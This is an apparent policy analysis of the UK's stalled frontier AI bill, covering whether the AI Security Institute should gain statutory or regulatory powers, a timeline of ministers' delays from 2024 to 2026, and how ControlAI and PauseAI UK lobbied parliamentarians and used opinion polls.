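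Independence would help AISI only if the company worried about publicity. In 2024 the MPs had to ask the government to name the developers, and a government that wants a company's investment may prefer not to name it. An independent AISI could publish the name itself, but it might hesitate because it would need the company's goodwill for the next model.

If AISI had a legal power to demand models, the dispute would shift from whether it gets access to how much it gets. A company could offer an ordinary customer account and claim to have complied, or hand over the full model only two days before launch. To be useful, an Act would therefore have to set a minimum level and period of access, or let AISI set them. Even if AISI found that a model could take over a hospital's network, the company could still release it. But few companies would want to do so once a minister had the finding, which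 could also count against them in court if someone were harmed.

Clement-Jones's clause would work less well in this case than its title suggests. AISI could inspect only where the model's capabilities posed a material risk to essential services, but inspection is the main way to find out whether they do. The company could reply that AISI had no evidence about a model it had never seen. AISI might point to the company's previous model or to an admission in its publicity, which could be enough if the courts interpreted "material risk" broadly. Suspension could also be difficult, because the power to inspect covers people "developing or deploying" a system, while the power to order a suspension applies to a "provider or operator". A company that had not yet released its model could argue that it was neither, though that argument would be weaker if its own staff were already using the model.

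AISI might avoid both problems by requiring early access in its safety standards, so that a company refusing access would fail to meet them. Under Kidron's clause, AISI would not need this requirement, because the company could not lawfully launch in Britain without AISI's approval.

A separate regulator could achieve the same result in more steps. AISI would report the refusal, the regulator would order the company to give access, AISI would run its tests and the regulator would consider the results. With three weeks to go, the two bodies would need to have already agreed who asks for what, or the company could spend much of that time dealing with overlapping requests.

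In every version, the company could release the model elsewhere but not in Britain. AISI might then never examine a model that attackers abroad could still use against British targets. Smith cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI that found companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK, compared with the United States.

### Should AISI be the regulator?

Campaigners and think tanks disagree about whether AISI could enforce the law and remain good at testing. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes AISI as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow louder. The Tony Blair Institute argued in 2024 that AISI should not become a regulator, because this would threaten its status as a trusted, independent technical body. The think tank wanted AISI to support outside assessments of frontier models and developers' safety practices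 instead.

In its November 2026 report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee attributed AISI's work so far to voluntary co-operation and access to talent, and said both "must be protected and strengthened". The MPs also wanted to close the gap in legal powers over model access, but the two aims could conflict if AISI itself used such powers against the companies. They held that the government, accountable to Parliament and informed by scientific institutions, must decide which risks society should accept. Being able to estimate how much a model would help a criminal gives a laboratory no special authority to decide how much help is tolerable.

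Companies might co-operate less with AISI if it had the power to penalise them. An engineer who suspects a weakness in a safeguard now has good reason to tell AISI, because AISI may help to fix it. If AISI could also fine the company for that weakness, the company's lawyers would want to read the message first. AISI would probably still receive the model but might lose the informal help that makes testing quicker. It would also be in the odd position of advising a company on a repair and then judging whether the repair was good enough.

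Companies have withheld models from AISI even though it has no statutory powers. Some developers failed to provide models in its first months, and in 2026 the leading companies held models back because the White House asked them to. In neither case were the companies trying to avoid a British fine. A legal duty might make it easier for a willing but nervous company to co-operate, because it could tell its shareholders and rivals that it had no choice.

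There is less evidence about how a statutory footing would affect staff. Many of AISI's technical specialists could earn far more at the companies they test. They may have joined for the research and early access to new models, and might not stay to prepare enforcement cases. This is a guess, since AISI has never had enforcement powers. Other technical regulators do employ specialists. Britain's nuclear regulator has inspectors who understand reactors, although it does not compete for them with companies that double their computing budgets every year or so.

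Separation would not solve the staffing problem, because the new regulator would need its own experts to judge whether AISI's findings were sound and to answer companies that disputed them. The obvious place to recruit those experts would be AISI. The regulator would also join a system in which, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), many regulators already deal with some harms from AI and no single body co-ordinates them.

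Much depends on what AISI would have to tell the regulator. If it passed on everything, companies would treat a conversation with AISI as a conversation with the regulator, and keeping the two bodies separate would protect very little. If it could keep what it learned confidential, the regulator might approve a model that AISI's own staff thought dangerous. The NCSC, which has faced a milder form of this problem, has said it will not pass on what an organisation tells it in confidence to the data protection regulator without first seeking that organisation's consent. That policy is reasonable when a company has lost customer records, but much harder to defend when a model could disable a power grid.

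Parliament could require AISI to report to the regulator any finding above a set level of danger, while letting it keep less serious weaknesses confidential with the developer until they were fixed. The regulator would have the power to demand access to a model, but would use it only after a developer refused, so companies that co-operated would notice little change. This seems the better arrangement if ministers can afford two expert bodies. If they can afford only one, the case for giving the powers to AISI is much stronger, because a regulator needs the expertise to understand the models.

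The government had not chosen by early December 2026. Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne in September that the government was examining how existing institutions needed to respond and keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Byrne records that on 30 November Burnham proposed that independent experts check whether developers manage their risks effectively, and suggested that they might work inside the companies. Those experts could come from AISI, a new regulator or a private firm, but without an Act they would all need the company's permission to come in.

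## Why the bill kept slipping

For the first year or so, ministers repeated their commitment to the frontier AI bill while one expected date after another passed. They then gradually stopped mentioning it when they spoke about AI, though no minister announced that the government had abandoned it. When ministers explained the delay, they said the proposals needed more work. The better-known explanation, that they wanted to please Donald Trump's administration, comes mainly from Labour sources who spoke anonymously to the Guardian.

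| Date | Promise or expectation | What happened | Official reason | Reported reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | An AI bill in the first King's Speech | One sentence on AI, with no bill attached | Ministers were still seeking the "appropriate" law | – |
| Autumn 2024 | A short bill on testing | No bill by Christmas | – | Fear of making Britain less attractive to AI companies |
| February 2025 | The short bill, early in the year | Delay to the summer at the earliest | DSIT was refining its proposals and would consult | Alignment with the Trump administration |
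| June 2025 | The short bill, that summer | A wider bill, in the next session | Ministers had no proposals ready | Alignment with the US; copyright |
| September 2025 | A consultation | Kendall replaced Kyle, still with no consultation | – | – |
| May 2026 | The wider bill, in the King's Speech | AI sandboxes in a growth bill | Ministers favoured rules for the use of AI | – |
| Starmer's last months | Compulsory pre-release testing | The work lapsed | – | – |
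| July 2026 | Any AI bill still under discussion | Burnham abolished DSIT | – | Critics feared that legislation would stall |

### The first King's Speech

A bill on the safety of AI systems was widely predicted before the King opened the new Parliament on 17 July 2024, Euronews (2024) reported. The speech had one sentence on the subject, which said the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. The UK government's *The King's Speech 2024* (2024), the official text, names planned bills in brackets after the promises they would carry out. It names the Employment Rights Bill just before the sentence on AI, but no bill after that sentence. The programme contained more than 35 bills, according to Reuters' *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models* (2024).

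This wording was weaker than the manifesto's. It committed ministers only to looking for the right law, so they had not strictly missed a deadline. The simplest explanation is that they had no bill. Labour had been in office for less than two weeks and had never said during the election campaign which companies or duties it had in mind. On 26 July Kyle said the government remained committed to AI legislation, and PoliticsHome quoted this back at his successor more than a year later.

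The scope of the legislation was already starting to widen. At Labour's conference that September, Feryal Clark, then AI minister, said she was "in the process of bringing forward legislation" to clarify the use of copyrighted material. Taylor Wessing's *New UK government new AI legislation* (2024) took this as a hint that the law might go beyond frontier AI safety.

### The short bill

*Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (Jackson, 2025) reports that Kyle said in November 2024 that he would legislate within the next year. Dame Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, had the impression that the bill was "coming soon". Christmas passed without a bill or a consultation.

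In late February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill until at least the summer because they wanted to align with Trump's new administration. The Labour source who said a bill had been ready before Christmas gave a different motive, which could have applied under any US president. According to Computing, the source said ministers were reluctant to introduce the bill because it could make Britain less attractive for AI research and business.

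The timing made the American explanation easy to believe. Earlier that month the US Vice President, JD Vance, had attacked Europe's "excessive regulation" at an AI summit in Paris, and Britain had joined the US in refusing to sign the summit's declaration. AISI lost the word "Safety" from its name a few days later. But Kyle still described the risks as serious. At the Munich Security Conference that same week, he said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy* later contrasted this remark with his failure to produce a bill.

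Officially, ministers still planned to legislate. On 10 February Lord Vallance, the science minister, told the Lords that existing regulators and a data bill dealt with other AI questions, "leaving frontier model control as the unregulated area". He said ministers sought to legislate there "in due course" (Parallel Parliament, *Monday 10th February 2025*, 2025). In March a DSIT spokesperson said the department was still refining its proposals and would hold a public consultation, also in due course.

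Vallance may have been blunter with MPs. *UK AI bill on ice* (2026), a blog post by thesolai, quotes him telling them that there was "no bill at the moment". This would be the frankest official statement of the period, but the evidence for it is poor. The post dates from May 2026 but describes a bill slipping from before Christmas to the summer, which happened in early 2025, so it is probably repeating old news. His answer in the Lords is better evidence and amounts to nearly the same thing, since he was still talking about "some form of legislation".

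Onwurah said in March that her committee had asked Vallance about the missing bill, and whether its absence was a response to Vance's and Elon Musk's criticism of European rules. Jackson's article doesn't include an answer from Vallance, so it is evidence of little more than her suspicion, although she was well placed to know what ministers were saying in private.

### From a short bill to a wide one

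Ministers next described the bill on 29 April 2025, when Vallance told parliamentarians that it would focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as a system with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, and on superintelligence, which would exceed them. It would leave out anything existing regulators already covered. Hersey (2025), in *UK's AI law to focus on levels of intelligence yet to exist*, took this to mean that ministers would hold the bill back for more advanced technology than people had expected. Kyle's version, five months earlier, had covered models that companies were about to release.

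In June the plan changed again, from a short bill to a much larger one at least a year away. Tech Monitor, summarising another Guardian report, said Kyle now expected to introduce a comprehensive bill covering both safety and copyright in the next session of Parliament. Unnamed sources said the King's Speech opening that session could come in May 2026.

Copyright became tied to the AI bill through a dispute over the government's data bill. Developers train AI models on enormous amounts of text, images and music, much of it under copyright, and the government had favoured allowing this unless the owner opted out. Elton John, Paul McCartney and other artists supported a campaign against this, and the House of Lords repeatedly tried to add protections for copyright owners to the data bill. A government source told the Guardian that the future AI bill could be the "vehicle" for settling the matter.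 This gave ministers something to offer their opponents, who could let the data bill pass and continue the argument later. Kyle also wrote to MPs promising a cross-party group of parliamentarians on the subject.

The AI bill, a fairly narrow law on testing, now depended on the copyright dispute, one of the most bitter in the government's programme. Parliament passed the data bill later in June, and the new Act gave ministers nine months to report on copyright and AI. They could hardly settle the copyright part of an AI bill before writing that report, so the earliest realistic date for the bill became March 2026, regardless of the US government's view.

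Ministers gave no dates that summer. On 25 June an MP asked when the government would bring forward proposals on AI, and Chris Bryant, a DSIT minister, promised them "as soon as we have legislative proposals", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). On 21 July, a year after the first King's Speech, the Conservative peer Lord Holmes asked Vallance when the consultation would appear and when a bill might follow, according to Parallel Parliament's *Monday 21st July 2025* (2025). That summer Vallance said the government remained committed to legislation, in nearly the same words Kyle had used the year before.

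### Kendall and the growth bill

In September 2025 Starmer moved Kyle to the business department and made Liz Kendall Technology Secretary. City AM pointed out that ministers had repeated their promise at London Tech Week in June but had not even published a consultation. Andrea Miotti, chief executive of ControlAI, complained that there was "still no bill in sight".

DSIT did consult that winter on relaxing AI rules. Its proposed AI Growth Lab would loosen some regulations in a controlled setting so that companies could test AI products in areas such as healthcare, planning and transport. The consultation closed on 2 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Science, Technology and Innovation closes consultation on AI Growth Lab*. The department evidently had enough staff to consult on AI law and chose to use them on the Growth Lab.

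The copyright report, published in March 2026, settled very little. Ministers retreated from their earlier plans and proposed to watch how transparency rules worked in other countries. Alastair Shaw, a lawyer at Hogan Lovells, told the Law Gazette not to expect legislation on copyright, or on related issues such as labelling, until the end of 2026 at the earliest. If the AI bill had to solve the copyright problem, it would be too late for the next King's Speech.

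The King's Speech on 13 May 2026 did not include an AI bill. *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill* (Jones, 2026) describes the legislation, which Labour had repeatedly promised, as "conspicuously absent". The main new measure for AI companies was the use of "sandboxes" under the Regulating for Growth Bill. *The King's Speech 2026 background briefing notes* (UK government, 2026) describe these as trials in which companies test products on real customers while the government modifies or suspends existing laws under strict controls. If a trial succeeded, the government could make the legal change permanent. Regulators would also have a stronger duty to consider economic growth, and ministers could tell them what growth meant in their field.

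According to the notes, the bill "is not about deregulation" and regulators would keep their core duties. But it could not replace the missing law. A sandbox might show whether an AI tool reads hospital scans well enough to use. AISI checks for dangers such as whether a model can help someone make a chemical weapon, and a developer could still refuse to let it test a model. Lewis Silkin's *King's Speech 2026* (2026) concluded that the government was, for now, dealing with AI through sandboxes and reforms to particular sectors rather than a separate law.

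A week after the speech, Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister, told MPs much the same. According to Westminster Brief, he listed AISI, a wider industry of firms that check AI systems, and "robust regulation at the point of use", which applies to organisations that use a model, such as hospitals or banks. Combining such regulation with voluntary testing was close to the Conservative policy that Labour's manifesto had promised to change.

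The Guardian reported on 18 September 2026 that work on compulsory pre-release testing had lapsed in the last months of Starmer's government. If so, work on the short bill's central idea had continued privately after the bill itself was abandoned, and ministers then dropped it with little notice outside government. Starmer's political weakness is a plausible reason, though this is an inference from the timing. Jones described him in May as facing his "sternest political test yet", and a prime minister in that position is unlikely to want a new dispute with American companies.

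The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026) records Kendall's evidence of 8 July 2026, twelve days before she left the government. Looking back on her ten months in the job, she said she was proudest of her support for British AI companies, a ban on social media for under-16s and her work for women in science and technology. For the summer and autumn, she planned to look at labels for AI-made content and at digital replicas, which copy a person's face or voice.

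### Weighing the causes

American pressure fits the delay of early 2025 well, but it cannot explain why Starmer's government declined to name a bill in July 2024, when Joe Biden was still President. Kyle also promised a law that November, after Trump had won the election. The evidence for 2025 is weaker than the number of articles suggests, because Computing, Tech Monitor and Jackson all relied on the Guardian's anonymous sources.

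Aligning with the US would have left ministers with little to put in a bill. By June 2025 the House of Representatives had narrowly passed a ten-year ban on American states enforcing AI rules (Jirotka and Grieman, New Statesman, 2025). The Senate later removed it.

Better evidence that ministers worry about Washington came only after Starmer left office. In September 2026 the White House asked companies to withhold models from AISI, a request it dropped in October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*, 2026). His remark is evidence of a fear of losing access in late 2026, but it doesn't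 show what Kyle feared in February 2025.

Copyright is a better documented cause of the delay. The Guardian reported the decision to put it in the AI bill, but the fight in the Lords, the deadline in the data Act and the retreat of March 2026 are all public. Copyright explains why the bill moved from the summer of 2025 to the following year, and partly why ministers had nothing ready in May 2026. It does not explain why they failed to go back to the short bill after pausing copyright reform, since a law about testing did not depend on an agreement with musicians. By October 2026 Narayan was even using copyright as a reason to have no bill, arguing that existing law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*).

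The wish for economic growth covers more of the period than either of the other explanations, and the public record clearly shows that ministers cared about it most. In January 2025 Starmer released the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which made little mention of safety. In the week he left DSIT, Kyle told business leaders at Mansion House how AI could cut red tape. Kendall's support for British AI companies included a £500 million fund and a £1.1 billion plan for hardware. The Growth Lab and the sandboxes followed.

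The government quite likely held back the frontier bill for the sake of growth, but this is not proven. The evidence is an anonymous source, who described a finished bill before Christmas 2024, and the judgement of outsiders such as Jirotka and Grieman, who blamed "the fear of hobbling a potential cash cow". The growth motive is also hard to separate from American pressure, since many of the companies Britain hoped to attract were American and the US government was openly hostile to European regulation. Because growth was a constant pressure, it explains why the bill kept losing to other priorities better than it explains any particular change of date. Trump's return and the copyright dispute explain those changes better.

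Ministers also never settled what the bill was for. Between November 2024 and June 2025, its purpose changed from testing the next models to controlling AGI, and then to a package that included copyright. Each version needed different experts and a different consultation, which may be why none appeared. Lack of parliamentary time is a poor excuse, because the first session lasted almost 22 months, nearly twice the usual length.

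Changes of minister explain only part of the delay. During Kyle's 14 months as Technology Secretary, the short bill was delayed past Christmas, then past the summer, and became a different proposal. Vallance, who had spoken for it in Parliament, stayed until July 2026. Kyle's departure did remove the person who had made the most definite promise, and his one-year deadline passed about two months later.

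The abolition of DSIT came two months after the King's Speech left out the bill, so it did not cause the earlier delays, but it may well have made a fresh start harder. Howse and Figueiredo (2026), in *What will the UK tech ministry's abolition mean for policy and regulation?*, expected slower policymaking now that three departments shared the work, and reported critics' warnings that legislation could stall. Civil Service World's *AI strategy is only as strong as its digital and data foundations* (2026) makes a similar argument about separating AI from digital and data policy. Before any minister could take a frontier AI bill to Parliament, officials who understand AISI, now in the Cabinet Office, would have to agree on a text with the officials who deal with AI companies, now mostly in the business department.

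Supporters of the change thought it could eventually produce a more coordinated policy, and AI did gain status. Narayan became the first AI minister to attend Cabinet, according to Stanciuc's *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister* (2026). Vallance's new AI Taskforce borrowed methods from the taskforce Britain set up during the Covid-19 pandemic, according to Saran's *Patrick Vallance returns as AI taskforce chair* (2026), but its job was to spread the use of AI, and it had not been asked to draft a law. At the end of July, Slaughter and May was still waiting to see whether any AI legislation remained on the agenda (*AI momentum shows no sign of slowing*, 2026).

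## How campaigners won support in Parliament and measured public opinion

While ministers put off the bill, two small groups tried to show them that Parliament and the public wanted it. ControlAI's staff met MPs and peers privately and asked them each to sign a public statement. PauseAI UK, which wants a worldwide pause in developing more powerful AI, trained volunteers to lobby their own MPs and organised protests. By early May 2026, ControlAI had 125 signatures and polls had found large majorities for regulation, but the government still left the bill out of that month's King's Speech.

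### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI began in the autumn of 2024 without any contacts in Parliament. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025), one of the group's policy advisers, says she first approached members with a known interest in AI. She found this slow and started writing to members who had shown none. If they did not answer, she kept writing. She reports that nobody got angry and a few thanked her for it.

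Two ControlAI staff usually gave each briefing, which lasted about 45 minutes. They opened with a 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, and passed round the list of signatories, which included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. García Martínez thought members would doubt such a claim from an unknown campaigner but take it seriously from the people building the technology. The staff then explained that developers train AI systems rather than program them line by line, and so do not fully understand how they work. They also brought poll results and press cuttings, which members often asked to keep.

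This suited busy people who knew little about the subject. García Martínez estimated that 80–85% of those she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. An MP typically has three to five staff, who spend much of their time on constituents' problems. Several members told her they were often lobbied by technology companies about the benefits of AI and were glad to hear about the risks.

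At the end of the meeting, the staff asked the member to sign ControlAI's statement and to suggest a colleague they could see next. The four-sentence statement cites the scientists and chief executives who believe that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". It says that specialised AI, in medicine for example, can "boost growth, innovation, and public services", but warns that superintelligent AI systems "would compromise national and global security". It ends by calling on the UK to secure the benefits of AI and reduce the risks by keeping its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

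Parliamentarians signed the statement even though MPs and parliamentary staff who saw the text early had warned that nobody would put their name to the word "extinction". This was perhaps because the sentence reports other people's opinion, which signatories need not share. Labour MPs could also easily accept the request at the end, which was only for the government to keep its own promise. The statement does not mention AISI, compulsory testing or a ban. ControlAI has since moved on to campaigning for a ban on superintelligence, but a signature on this text is not evidence that a member supports one.

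Once a member signed, ControlAI asked for something more public, such as a speech, an article or a question to a minister. After one parliamentarian interrupted a briefing to ask what they could do about the problem, García Martínez began raising these next steps earlier. Some supporters later proposed amendments to the cyber security bill.

### How many signed

García Martínez had briefed just over 70 parliamentarians by mid-May 2025, and one in three of them had signed. Her second article, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, reports that she held more than 150 meetings between September 2024 and February 2026. Of these, 140 were first briefings, 126 with parliamentarians in person and 14 with their staff. MPs made up 42% of the total, peers 35%, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22%.

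ControlAI launched the statement publicly on 6 February 2025 with 16 signatories, according to TIME's *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does*. It had more than 100 by early December, according to Clarke (2025), in *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls*, who cites the Guardian, and 125 by 5 May 2026. Fortune (2026) still gave the figure as "more than 125" on 30 July. Growth appears to have slowed, from about eight new signatories a month up to December 2025 to at most five a month from then until May, although García Martínez wrote in early 2026 that the message was spreading faster and faster.

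The total also overstates the group's strength at Westminster. The May count, from lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, includes 93 members of the Commons and Lords, split almost equally between the two Houses, and 32 members of the devolved legislatures, who cannot vote on a bill in the UK Parliament. About 46 MPs, or 7% of the Commons, had therefore signed.

ControlAI recruited parliamentarians quickly for a group with about three people working on the UK Parliament. Of the politicians it met who had not yet backed the campaign, nearly half signed after the meeting. lgonza compares this pace with that of eight other British campaigns, including Zero Hour, which took five and a half years to win 246 parliamentarians' support for its climate and nature bill. The comparison comes from members of Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI and which some ControlAI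 staff helped to found. They disclose this connection and conclude that ControlAI deserves more funding.

Another of their examples shows that recruitment speed may matter little. Friends of the Earth launched its Big Ask campaign for a climate law in May 2005, and a climate bill appeared in the Queen's Speech 18 months later. ControlAI had been lobbying for about as long when the government left its bill out of the King's Speech. But the Big Ask had major advantages, including a coalition of over 100 organisations and around 200,000 people who wrote to their MPs, and by 2005 most politicians already accepted that climate change was a problem.

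ControlAI has tried to build public pressure of this kind with an online tool for writing to politicians. About a quarter of the 200,000 people on its mailing list live in the UK, and they have sent more than 10,000 emails. lgonza attributes only five to ten signatures to these emails, or one per 1,000 to 2,000 sent. García Martínez thinks the emails also helped by making MPs more willing to meet her.

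### Volunteers, think tanks and their funders

PauseAI UK depends much more on its volunteers. In June 2025 it trained about 60 volunteers from several countries at a conference in London. Its local groups give talks, take members to meet their MP and arrange transport to protests, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*. In August 2025 volunteers asked their MPs to sign an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety promises, and 63 politicians signed. In February 2026 the group helped organise a march of about 300 people past the London offices of OpenAI and other technology companies.

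The group also did some of the work that MPs' staff might otherwise do. It proposed a parliamentary debate on AI safety for December 2025, helped organise it, sent a memo to every MP and drafted some of the speeches. Two months earlier it had shown a documentary in Parliament about SB 1047, the Californian AI bill, partly to prepare members for lobbying by technology companies.

Think tanks work mainly through reports, consultation responses and meetings with officials. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience set out 34 proposals for AI emergencies, and the Ada Lovelace Institute published tests for judging a bill. Few MPs will read such papers in full, and García Martínez argues that research alone seldom gets the message out. But officials writing the bill would need the think tanks' work, or ControlAI's own much longer draft bill, because ControlAI's four sentences would not help them define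 a frontier model or decide who should test it.

PauseAI UK publishes its expenses in a prospectus for donors. It spends about £100,000 a year, and its parent organisation, PauseAI Global, covered all of this until mid-2026. Shortly before that funding was due to end, PauseAI UK had raised about £5,000 from individuals to replace it.

ControlAI is a non-profit that had 9 to 15 full-time staff in 2025 and early 2026. lgonza, who urges donors to give it more, does not name its existing donors. The UK's official register of lobbyists would not show them either, because it covers only consultants who lobby for clients, not an organisation's own employees. It therefore also omits the big AI companies' in-house lobbyists.

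The Ada Lovelace Institute gets its core funding from the Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust, and public research money paid for one of the surveys described below. The Tony Blair Institute has received very large donations from the foundation of Larry Ellison, co-founder of Oracle, which sells computing power to AI companies.

### The debates of December 2025 and January 2026

The debate that PauseAI UK had proposed took place on 10 December 2025 in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating chamber, where MPs do not vote on the subject. The transcript is in Parallel Parliament (2025). Iqbal Mohamed, the independent MP who opened the debate, thanked two PauseAI staff by name and urged colleagues to read the group's briefing. ControlAI's staff watched from the public gallery.

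Mohamed asked for an AI bill and pointed out that AISI relied on companies' goodwill. Anneliese Dodds, a former Labour minister, wanted a timetable for the bill and asked whether it would require companies to have frontier models tested before release. She did not fully accept the government's assurance that companies were keeping their international commitments. Shockat Adam, another independent, called for a stronger statutory remit for AISI, and Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru wanted a global ban on superintelligence until people could understand and control it.

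Some MPs did not want new rules for models. The Liberal Democrat Martin Wrigley compared regulating AI as a technology to regulating the wheel instead of the car. The Conservative Ben Spencer accused Labour of repeatedly delaying its promised rules and said the uncertainty was discouraging investment, but warned against copying the EU. Most backbenchers had three minutes each, and many used them to discuss chatbots, copyright, deepfakes or bias. In their speeches, they expressed broad concern about AI but agreed much less on a frontier bill.

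Kanishka Narayan, replying for the government, said that "the vast majority of AI should be regulated at the point of use". He told Dodds that ministers "do not speculate on legislation" and would keep Parliament informed about the timing of "any consultation". Kendall had been more definite the week before, when she effectively ruled out an overarching AI bill for the foreseeable future, according to Hersey (2025) in *UK public wants independent AI regulation and regulator, survey indicates*. That left some room for a short bill on frontier models, which would not have been overarching, but Narayan did not address the distinction.

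Peers debated the risks of AI on 8 January 2026 at the request of Lord Fairfax of Cameron. A House of Lords Library briefing said that some abilities AI would need to escape human control were improving, but that experts disagreed about when, if ever, loss of control would become a significant risk. ControlAI's list of famous names does not show this disagreement.

Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026) records Lord Clement-Jones saying that Britain needed "binding legislation with clear mandates, not advisory powers" before anyone built superintelligence. Lord Leong, for the government, repeated Narayan's argument for regulating AI where people use it. Clement-Jones interrupted to ask whether this gave "a free pass to general AI developers". Leong replied that AI had several layers, including infrastructure, data and models, and asked: "At which level are we going to regulate?" He said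 the government was still working out the best answer. Labour had already chosen a level in its manifesto 18 months earlier, when it promised rules for the companies developing the models.

The Lords held a second debate that month, on an international moratorium on superintelligence. ControlAI says in its *2025 Impact report* that it "sparked" both debates. Its briefings probably helped, but Clement-Jones told peers he had signed a different appeal, the AI Red Lines initiative, and he had worked on AI policy for years before ControlAI existed.

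### What ControlAI's poll found

ControlAI commissioned its main poll from YouGov, which questioned 2,344 adults online on 16 and 17 January 2025 and weighted the answers to represent the adult population. Most of the results below come from ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025), and the figure for a new regulator comes from García Martínez.

| Proposal | Support |
|---|---|
| Developers must prove that systems are safe before release | 87% |
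| Compulsory testing of advanced models by AISI | 82% |
| A UK AI regulator | 79% |
| AISI as a regulator | 74% |
| Licences for AI development | 71% |
| A ban on AI that can make itself more capable | 63% |
| A ban on AI that is smarter than humans | 60% |

Support was highest for safety checks and lowest for ControlAI's central demand, a ban. Support also seems to have changed little over time. ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023) reported that 60% of respondents in an October 2023 survey wanted public policy to prevent superintelligent AI, though the wording was different.

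ControlAI's summary lists topics and percentages but not the questions YouGov asked, so it is unclear exactly what the 74% who supported AISI were endorsing. TIME describes the question as being about a Labour pledge to put AISI into law and give it the power to act as a regulator. These are two separate reforms, and the government had promised only the first. Someone who liked only one of them might still have said yes.

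Some reported figures are even higher but harder to check. City AM reported in September 2025 that 96% of the public wanted audits of powerful AI systems, 95% wanted a power to shut down unsafe ones and 90% wanted companies to get approval before training frontier models. It credited YouGov but gave no sponsor, date, sample size or question. These figures may come from ControlAI's poll, since several others in the article match it, but ControlAI's own summary has no figure above 87%. YouGov may have put these questions only to people who already wanted a regulator, in which case the 96% would be about 76% of all adults. Without the questions, the 96% figure is not good evidence of what the whole public thinks.

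### Does support survive a trade-off?

Other sponsors have found similar demand for regulation. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) reports on a joint survey with the Alan Turing Institute of 3,513 people. In it, 72% said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in the previous survey. NatCen, which carried out the survey, summarises this as 72% supporting such laws, although respondents had said only that laws would make them more comfortable. In the same survey, 58% thought an independent regulator should be responsible for AI safety, well below the 79% in ControlAI's poll who wanted a regulator.

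In a later poll of 1,928 adults, the Ada Lovelace Institute mentioned a possible delay. According to Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations*, 89% agreed that companies should not roll out AI products until they are proved safe, "even if this slows things down". The same proportion wanted an independent regulator with enforcement powers, according to CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation*. But people tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, and far fewer might accept a delay to a cancer drug than a delay described only in general terms.

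The best test is *UK Compass*, a December 2025 survey by Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights, for which YouGov collected the data. It made 2,774 adults (the number after weighting) choose between opposing positions. The authors also advise campaigners on how to win support for regulation, so they are not neutral, but their method is harder on regulation than a simple yes-or-no question. These are four of the six choices:

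| Choice | More protection | Fewer restrictions | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government powers to investigate, audit and halt risky AI, or voluntary safety management by companies | 78% | 10% | 11% |
| Limits on using copyrighted work to train AI, or access to it to keep the UK competitive | 70% | 17% | 14% |
| Concern about dependence on American AI, or use of it to stay at the cutting edge | 69% | 15% | 16% |
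| No sharing of anonymised NHS records with companies, or sharing to develop treatments | 48% | 41% | 11% |

On copyright and American technology, large majorities chose protection even though the question mentioned an economic benefit they might lose. When the benefit was new medical treatments, protection led by only seven points. Support for protection appears to hold against a general promise of growth but weaken when people can see what they would give up.

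The question on government powers, the closest to the frontier AI bill, included no drawbacks. Even so, only 44% of people strongly preferred those powers, and another third leaned that way. Nobody asked them to choose between compulsory testing and quick access to the newest American models, the choice ministers later said Britain might face. One guess is that the 69% who worried about depending on American technology might not mind a delay.

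*UK Compass* also found that 54% of people had no opinion of AISI, and that those who did were more likely to view it unfavourably than favourably. Many of the 74% who backed AISI in ControlAI's poll were therefore probably judging a description they had just read. Independent regulators had the best net rating of any institution tested, so the public may care more about having an independent watchdog than about which body it is. Although 80% distrusted the government's ability to control AI, most wanted it to have stronger powers.

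The Tony Blair Institute surveyed 3,727 adults with Ipsos in June 2025 and found that 39% saw AI as an economic risk and 20% as an opportunity, according to *UK Compass*. A majority thought the government should have the main responsibility for making AI safe. The institute wants Britain to adopt AI faster, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate public fear. *New report calls for decisive government action to help build public trust* (Margetts and Mökander, 2025) describes the institute's worry that public mistrust could undermine the government's plans for growth. That risk gives even a minister who cares mostly about growth a reason to regulate.

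### Influence on ministers

A majority in a poll threatens a government only if people care enough to change their vote. *UK Compass* found that people who had stopped supporting Labour since 2024 were more worried about AI than those who had stayed, but they may have left because of the cost of living, the NHS or something else. The survey gives stronger evidence about political activity between elections. People who wanted stronger rules were more likely to sign petitions or contact their MP, so MPs probably hear from them more often than from people who prefer light-touch regulation.

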